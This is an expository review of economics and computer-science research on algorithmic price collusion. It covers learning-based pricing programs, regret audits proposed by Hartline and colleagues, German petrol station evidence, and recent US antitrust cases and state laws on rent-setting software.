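The 2021 paper maintains that collusion is genuine among programs that explore at random. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso partly disagree. They accept that the programs deter a single price cut, but point out that the programs fail to find longer plans that would be profitable. Exploration has almost stopped by the time prices settle, so the programs no longer try the deviations that could reveal errors in their estimates.

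Abada and Lambin likewise attribute apparently collusive prices to imperfect exploration. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) supports this explanation by proving that Q-learning firms can get stuck at supracompetitive prices once experimentation ends, and it gives a lower bound on the probability that this happens. It classifies these prices as spurious.

But more exploration does not always bring prices down. In the 2020 experiment, the number of random trials per table entry ranged from about 4 to 450, and profit gains tended to be highest when exploration was extensive and learning was slow. Yet Bichler and colleagues report that Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov found no collusion among Q-learning programs that explored enough. The disagreement is hard to resolve by counting trials, because a program learns little about price cuts when its rival is also choosing prices at random.

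#### Ignoring the rival when estimating demand

Programs can also keep prices high because they have the wrong model of demand, like the oblivious sellers of Wu and Zeevi. Hansen, Misra and Pai studied two sellers that used upper confidence bounds, each treating its profit as if it depended only on its own price. When profits contained little random noise, the sellers ended up trying high and low prices at the same times, which hid the benefit of cutting one's price while the other seller's stayed high.

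*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that prices can settle above the Nash price even if sellers start by choosing prices independently. Each seller first tries random prices, then sets its price from a demand line fitted to its own past prices and sales. If the sellers' average starting prices are fairly similar and on the same side of the Nash price, their later prices move up or down together. The fitted lines then make demand look less sensitive to price than it is, and the sellers end up charging more than the Nash price.

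Under their formula, sellers with the same average starting price can end up charging more if they start lower. In the price-setting duopoly of Wu and Zeevi described earlier, the Nash price is 1.56 and the cartel price is 2.08. If both sellers start around 1.80, they stay there, but if they start around 1.20, well below Nash, they end up at 2.08. The formula applies when the initial variation in prices is very small and the sellers keep setting prices for a very long time, but the researchers also found supracompetitive prices in shorter simulations based on the Boston rental market.

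In these simulations, the sellers stop experimenting after the first phase. Two related studies that Baek and colleagues cite found that prices converge to the Nash level if sellers keep making independent random changes. Wu and Zeevi's result for continued exploration agrees. Whether this kind of mistake lasts therefore depends on whether firms are willing to keep paying for experiments.

Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, show that firms using a mistaken model can produce what looks like a price war. Their two firms are short-sighted and cannot communicate or carry out punishments. Each estimates how its rival's price moves with its own. Occasionally, the two prices happen to rise together, and each firm starts to believe that the other will match its increases. A firm that expects an exact match chooses the cartel price, since it no longer expects to lose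 customers to its rival. Prices climb rapidly to about that level. The correlation then fades, and the firms undercut each other until prices are back near the Nash level.

### Reading a strategy graph

A complete map of two programs' strategies contains more information than their reaction to a single price cut. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) propose drawing this map as a graph. Each point is a pair of prices the firms might have charged last period, and an arrow connects it to the pair they would charge next. Following the arrows eventually leads to a price pair or cycle that repeats forever, called an attractor.

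To find out what collusion looks like on such a graph, the researchers used a version of the logit market with only three prices: the Nash price, the cartel price and the midpoint between them. This market has nine price pairs, and Meylahn's earlier work makes it possible to list all 101 strategy pairs that are Nash equilibria of the repeated game at some discount factor.

In one competitive equilibrium, all nine price pairs lead directly to both firms charging the Nash price. In one fully collusive equilibrium, firms that both charge the cartel price keep charging it. The other price pairs lead to both firms charging the Nash price, after which both return to the cartel price. The most profitable way to cheat is to charge the middle price, which earns 41.0 per hundred potential buyers instead of 33.75. The cheating firm then earns 22.3 in the punishment period, so cheating is unprofitable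 if the discount factor is above about 0.63.

Punishment therefore creates a bottleneck, a point that many routes pass through on the way back to high prices. The table shows three measures, averaged over each group of equilibria. The bottleneck measure counts the routes that pass through the busiest point outside the attractor, including the route that starts there.

| | Competitive | Partly collusive | Fully collusive |
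|---|---|---|---|
| Number of equilibria | 28 | 48 | 25 |
| Profit gain | 0 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Routes through the bottleneck | 1.0 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Points leading directly to the attractor | 6.8 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Average steps to the attractor | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Eschenbaum and Meylahn then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with fifteen prices and discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. Across all runs, the profit gain had a correlation of 0.67 with the bottleneck measure and −0.67 with the number of points leading directly to the attractor. Neither measure was informative among the most impatient programs, which hardly ever sustained high profits. In runs with a discount factor of 0.95 and a profit gain above 0.8, 223 of a possible 224 routes typically passed through the bottleneck. The correlations had the same signs with a second learning algorithm and when the researchers paired programs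 from different runs.

This is good evidence that profitable pairs tend to have bottlenecks, but weaker evidence that the bottlenecks deter cheating. The researchers knew which strategies were equilibria in the three-price game, but for the trained programs they compared the graphs only with profits, which mistakes can also raise. The duopoly in which firm 1 wrongly makes 17 units could have the same kind of bottleneck as a punishment scheme, even though firm 1 would profit by cheating repeatedly.

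The method can also miss collusion. Of the 28 equilibria in the competitive group, 27 contain a grim trigger that can sustain a high price. Most points on the graph of such an equilibrium lead to the Nash price, so the high-price part is easy to overlook. The trained programs rarely learned such strategies.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe their method as a way to select programs for closer study. It has no cutoff separating collusive from competitive graphs. A graph without price labels also can't show whether the attractor's prices are high. An investigator who has the strategies can add the prices and run the complete-plan test on the same data.

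### Definitions by outcome, strategy and agreement

Part of the disagreement is about what "collusion" means. Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn define algorithmic collusion by its outcome, as persistent supracompetitive results that learning algorithms produce without anyone designing them to. Buyers pay the same high price whatever causes it, and a researcher with reliable benchmarks can measure the outcome directly. However, the definition also includes high prices set by programs that failed to learn. Bichler and colleagues use it too, while acknowledging that supracompetitive pricing and collusion are different.

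Pai and colleagues, like Calvano and colleagues, define collusion by the strategies firms use. A firm's behaviour must depend on what happened before, and its response to a rival's price cut must make that cut unprofitable. This definition excludes high prices that result from mistakes, but it also excludes the market studied by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, in which an optimizer facing a no-regret learner raises prices without threats.

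Under competition law, collusion generally requires an agreement. Cho and Williams quote the legal scholar Maurice Stucke, who explains that the main US antitrust statute allows firms to knowingly set similar prices as long as they have not agreed to do so. The same market can count as collusive under one of the three definitions but not another.

| Market | By outcome | By strategy | By agreement |
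|---|---|---|---|
| Programs without memory that never discover profitable price cuts | Yes | No | No |
| Independently chosen programs that punish price cuts | Yes | Yes | No |
| An optimizer exploiting a no-regret learner | Yes | No | No |
| Firms that agree to fix prices but fail to raise them | No | No | Yes |

A simulation's setup can matter under the last definition. Den Boer and colleagues point out that the Q-learning firms in these experiments use the same algorithm, with the same settings and possible prices, and start at the same time. They argue that real firms might need an explicit agreement to coordinate so closely. If so, an investigator might find evidence of collusion in how the firms chose their software, even if the programs never communicated.

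## Judging a real market when costs and demand are unknown

All three benchmarks depend on costs and demand, but an investigator of a real market often has only prices and sales. Suppose two firms sell 9 units each at a price of 22. In the running duopoly example, where demand is p = 40 − Q and each unit costs 4, this is the cartel outcome. With the same demand, it would be the Nash outcome if each unit cost 13 and the Walrasian outcome if each unit cost 22. Which benchmark the sales match also depends on demand. If each unit cost 4 but demand were p = 58 − 2Q, buyers would still take 18 units at a price of 22, but this would be the Nash outcome.

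Testing the programs' strategies is an alternative only if the investigator can obtain and rerun the programs. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt that this is enough, because a neural network's code gives little indication of how it will behave, and a program might behave well only in tests, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. They propose auditing the records a seller's program keeps while it is in use.

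### What the auditor looks for

A seller's swap regret is how much more it could have earned by replacing each price it charged with another. The auditor passes the seller if its swap regret is low at some cost the auditor considers plausible. A seller can pass whatever its rivals do, and the auditor needs only that seller's records. If every seller has low swap regret at its true cost, the joint record of their prices is close to a correlated equilibrium.

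External regret can miss collusion when a seller has private information, so Hartline and colleagues do not use it. In their example, the sellers' costs are 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's values for the two products are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Seller 1 can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. The sellers collude by charging 0.66, except that seller 1 charges those buyers 0.30. Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than the 0.177 it would have earned at the best fixed price, so it has no external regret. It does have swap regret, because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

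### The audit step by step

In each period, the seller's program logs the price it charged, the amount it sold, and the probability it gave to each possible price. The auditor needs these probabilities because the log shows sales at only one price per period, while regret depends on what the seller would have sold at other prices.

To estimate sales at each possible price, the auditor divides the sales in each period by the probability that the seller would charge the price it did, and enters zero for every other price. Suppose seller 1 has two possible prices and its rival always charges 0.65. Seller 1 charges 0.60 with probability 0.95 and sells to 34 percent of buyers, and charges 0.50 with probability 0.05 and sells to 44 percent. The estimate for 0.50 is 0.44/0.05, or 8.8, in periods when seller 1 charges that price, and zero in all others. No single estimate is realistic, but on average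 they equal 0.05 × 8.8, or 0.44, which is the true share of buyers at that price.

The auditor then assumes a cost and calculates how much the seller would have gained by replacing each price with the best alternative. At a cost of 0.10, the seller earns 0.170 per buyer by charging 0.60 and would earn 0.176 by charging 0.50. Switching in 95 percent of periods would have raised its average profit by about 0.006, which is its swap regret.

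Next, the auditor repeats the calculation for every cost in a range chosen in advance and keeps the lowest regret. At a cost of 0.16, the two prices in the example are equally profitable, so regret is zero. The search is quick because the gain from replacing one price with another changes linearly with the assumed cost.

Finally, the auditor adds a margin of error. If the smallest probability the program gives to any price is the same in every period, the margin is

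k × highest price × (1/π + 1) × √(2 ln(2k²/α) / T)

Here k is the number of possible prices, π is that smallest probability, α is the accepted risk of a wrong verdict, and T is the number of periods. The seller passes if its lowest regret plus the margin is no more than twice a target level. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is within the target will very probably pass. A seller whose regret is at least twice the target at every plausible cost will very probably fail.

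A program that rarely tries some prices has a large margin of error, so it will fail the test even if it prices competitively. Hartline and colleagues show that a firm can fix this in most no-regret programs by having the program set a random price with a small probability, which slightly reduces profit.

### Prices the seller never tries

The 2024 audit requires the program to give every price some chance of being chosen in every period. Many reasonable sellers would not do this, for example because they only use prices that end in 99. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop this requirement and calculate the highest regret consistent with the log.

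If a price had no chance of being chosen in some period, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price that did have a chance. The seller could not have sold more than that, because demand does not rise with price. If no lower price had a chance, the auditor assumes every buyer would have bought. Hartline and colleagues prove that, in the long run, no audit that reliably fails sellers with high regret can be more lenient than this. They also show that when a log does not record the probabilities, the auditor can estimate them from the prices charged in nearby periods, provided the program changes slowly.

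An honest seller can still fail the refined audit. In the market with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, the Nash prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose the possible prices run from 0.05 to 0.95 and seller 1 always charges 0.50, selling to 40 percent of buyers and earning 0.16 per buyer. Seller 1 has no true regret. But the auditor has no record of sales at other prices, and must assume that the same 40 percent would have paid 0.95. This gives a regret of at least 0.18 at any assumed cost. To pass, the seller would have to try higher and lower prices occasionally to show that they are less profitable.

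### High prices without external regret

The 2025 paper gives an example where external regret does not detect high prices even though neither seller has private information. The sellers have no costs and can charge 0, 1, 2 or 3, and every buyer buys from one of them. In the most profitable equilibrium, both charge 2 and earn 1.23 and 0.77 per period. Seller 2 uses a mean-based program, such as multiplicative weights, which favours the prices with the best past profits.

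Suppose seller 1 charges 1 for a million periods and then 3 for 1.1 million. Seller 2 soon settles on 1 in the first phase, although it would have earned almost as much by charging 3, so it quickly moves to 3 when seller 1 does. Charging 2 would now earn seller 2 more than charging 3, but it would have earned less in the first phase. Total earnings from charging 2 would take about 1.13 million periods to catch up, which is longer than the second phase lasts.

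Over the whole run, the sellers earn 1.26 and 0.79 per period, more than at the equilibrium. Neither could have earned noticeably more at any fixed price, so both would pass an audit of external regret. But they would fail an audit of swap regret, because seller 1 would have earned more by charging 2 whenever it charged 1, and seller 2 would have earned more by charging 2 whenever it charged 3.

Buyers lose little in this example, since they pay 2.05 on average instead of 2. External regret can also fail to detect much greater harm, as in the two-price scheme of Nisan and Zerah.

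The auditor has to check every seller because, in the market studied by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, a learner with no swap regret would pass the audit while the optimizer that keeps prices high would fail it.

### A high assumed cost can hide collusion

The audit's main weakness is that it accepts any plausible cost that makes the seller look competitive. Hartline and colleagues ran 100 simulations of two Q-learning programs without memory, each lasting a million periods, again with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Most runs ended at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55.

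At seller 1's true cost of 0.1, the audit estimated a regret of about 0.012. At an assumed cost of 0.3, the estimate fell to about 0.003. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor accepted costs up to 0.3. Better sales data would not solve this, because regret calculated from the true demand was also low at a cost of 0.25. If the rival charges 0.65, the best price on the grid is 0.60 for a seller with any cost from about 0.21 to 0.31. The seller did not have to lie about its cost, since the program used the true cost and still settled on a price that suits a higher one.

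The table shows the same problem in the running duopoly, with each firm making half the output.

| Joint output | Price | Regret per firm at the true cost of 4 | Cost at which regret is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (Nash) | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 23 | 17 | 0.56 | 5.5 |
| 21 | 19 | 5.06 | 8.5 |
| 18 (collusive) | 22 | 20.25 | 13 |

An auditor who accepted a cost of 13 would find nothing wrong with the full cartel. If the auditor knew that the cost was between 2 and 6, the cartel's regret would be at least 12.25 per firm, but firms that made 23 units in total would appear to have no regret. Each unit added to the highest cost the auditor accepts lets the firms raise the price by two thirds of a unit without appearing to have regret.

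Both papers suggest that software vendors could log the costs that sellers enter. The 2025 paper also draws on US antitrust law, under which some practices are illegal per se, without any inquiry into their effects, while others fall under the rule of reason, where a court examines the circumstances. Failing the audit could be a per se violation, with a separate inquiry under the rule of reason to decide which costs are believable. The audit assumes that a seller's cost stays the same, which would be a problem for a petrol station whose wholesale price keeps changing.

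The amount of data required is another serious limit. The simulation had 19 possible prices, and the programs explored in 1 percent of periods. If they explored all prices equally, the least likely price had about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being chosen in a given period. At 95 percent confidence, the margin of error after a million periods would then be about 150, in a market where no seller can earn even 1 per period. Reducing the margin to 0.006 would take more than 600 trillion periods. The simulation compared the estimates alone with the threshold, so it does not show that the complete audit would work with a million periods of data. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis needs a great deal of data and leave reducing that requirement as an open problem.

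A failed audit does not prove collusion. Programs that optimize badly also fail, though Hartline and colleagues argue that firms have little reason to use them. Hartline adds that a seller who deliberately sets a high price for others to follow looks the same in the data as one who doesn't know the price is too high. A pass is also weak evidence of how the program will behave in future. If a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive program and gets the competitive one, the seller will pass the audit.

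### Equilibria that programs can compute but not learn

The audit allows sellers' prices to move together as long as each seller makes good use of the information its own prices reveal. Stricter proposed rules would require pricing programs to act independently, without exchanging useful information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that good learning programs cannot always meet this requirement.

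An information-value-free equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which each player could do just as well by sticking to one fixed action, so information about the other players' actions has no value to that player. Every Nash equilibrium is information-value-free. To learn such an equilibrium, players must have no swap regret and earn no more than their best fixed action would have earned.

Given the payoffs of a two-player game, a computer can find such an equilibrium quickly. For each possible pair of best fixed actions, it tries to solve a set of linear conditions, and at least one pair has a solution.

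Learning an information-value-free equilibrium through repeated play is harder. Hartline and colleagues consider smooth learners, which move only gradually from one action to another that is slightly better. Examples include multiplicative weights, follow the perturbed leader, online gradient ascent and the swap-regret versions of all three. They prove that any program with no swap regret against smooth learners can be paired with one such learner so that, for every sufficiently long run, there is a game in which the pair's record of play misses the equilibrium conditions by at least a fixed amount. This amount does not shrink as runs get longer, so the record cannot approach a Nash equilibrium either.

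The main idea of the proof uses a player with three actions, whose payoffs depend on a state the player does not control.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| State 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose state 1 lasts for 200 periods and state 2 for the next 200. If we ignore small amounts of regret, the player must choose action 1 throughout the first half, because the state might never change, and so earns 100. In the second half, it can choose action 1 at most 100 times. If it did so more often, it would have earned more by replacing action 1 with action 3 throughout. It can't choose action 3 in the second half, because action 2 would have earned more. It must therefore choose action 2 at least 100 times, which brings its total payoff to at least 100, while no fixed action would have earned more than zero.

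The player does better than any fixed action would because its choices partly track the state. In the full proof, a smooth learner replaces the state, and the two programs' actions become correlated even though neither sends a message.

Hartline and colleagues conclude that a blanket ban on implicit information exchange would rule out programs that optimize properly. They criticize a federal bill introduced in January 2025 and recent laws in California and New York for this reason. They prefer statistical tests of market data, legal protection for programs that pass, and closer scrutiny of shared vendors and pooled data.

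The theorem supports only part of this argument. It concerns specially constructed games, and no-regret programs do reach the Nash price in some markets, including the running duopoly example. In the theorem, a program also learns only from its own payoffs. A law that stops a vendor from pooling competitors' confidential data does not block such learning, so the theorem is not an argument against such a law.

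Hartline and colleagues also see the result as evidence against using Nash equilibrium as the competitive standard in algorithmic markets generally. This makes no difference in the duopoly used as the running example, because the Nash outcome is its only correlated equilibrium.

### Before-and-after evidence from German petrol stations

Researchers can study the effect of pricing software by comparing firms before and after they adopt it, without calculating a benchmark. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did this for petrol stations in Germany, where stations must report price changes to the authorities in real time. Their data cover every station from January 2016 to December 2018, a period that includes 2017, when pricing software became widely available.

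The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks. About 30 percent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, such as having better managers. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Head offices often help stations pay for new technology, and a head office's decisions should not depend on conditions at a single station. A second method, based on local broadband quality, gave similar but somewhat larger estimates.

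| Stations compared | Change in average margin per litre |
|---|---|
| All adopters | Up 0.8 cents, or about 9 percent |
| Adopters with no competitor in their postcode | No significant change |
| Adopters with competitors in their postcode | Up 0.9 cents |
| Two-station markets where one station adopted | No change |
| Two-station markets where both adopted | Up 3.2 cents, or about 38 percent |

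The comparison with single-station markets is the most informative part of the design. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand or wholesale prices better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. Margins at those stations did not change significantly, which suggests that the software weakened competition.

In two-station markets, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted pricing programs. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Assad and colleagues take this as evidence that the programs learned that undercutting is unprofitable. In the journal version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) find the same pattern in three-station markets, where margins rise only if all three stations adopt.

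The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier working paper by Assad put the increase in two-station markets at 28 percent instead of 38 percent. The method would also give misleading results if brands changed their pricing policy in other ways when they introduced the software. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, say only that adoption "may have softened competition".

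Even an exact estimate of the margin increase would not show how close the stations came to a cartel. Suppose margins rise by 38 percent in the duopoly from the running example. If the firms start at the Nash margin of 12, the price rises from 16 to 20.6 and the profit gain is 0.94. If they start at a margin of 8.7, the same increase only brings them up to the Nash margin. The study is good evidence that buyers paid more because of the software, but it doesn't establish which of these cases fits the German market.

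### High prices without an agreement under US law

Hartline and colleagues (2024) explain that courts applying the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, found illegal collusion without an explicit agreement in cases from 1939 and 1946, but that later decisions require one. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high by recognizing their shared interests, as "not in itself unlawful". Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but not from similar prices alone. They are cautious partly because a judge can't easily order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react.

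Federal courts have not relaxed this requirement for pricing software. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit appeals court repeated that using the same vendor or pricing tool does not create an agreement, according to *RealPage Settlement Shows DOJ Not Treating Algorithmic Pricing as Inherently Illegal*, by the law firm Duane Morris.

The most prominent federal case ended without a ruling on the question. The Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, for allegedly helping landlords share confidential data and align their rents. Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* dates the proposed settlement to November 24, 2025. According to the law firm Patterson Belknap, the terms allow RealPage to use competitors' confidential data only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. A court-approved monitor would check compliance. Doane, Froeb and colleagues note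 that the RealPage settlements reached by early 2026 included no finding that anyone had violated the Sherman Act.

State law has changed more. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* reports that California now lets plaintiffs bring a conspiracy claim without first ruling out that the firms acted independently. Connecticut has restricted the use of rent-setting software since January 1, 2026.

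Since December 15, 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents with algorithms that analyse information from several landlords, whether or not the information is public. RealPage has challenged the law in court. According to Morrison Foerster, the ban could cover a program that a landlord runs alone if it tracks competitors' advertised rents. A bandit program that learned only from the landlord's own rents and vacancies would apparently remain legal, even if it ended up setting rents as high as a cartel would.
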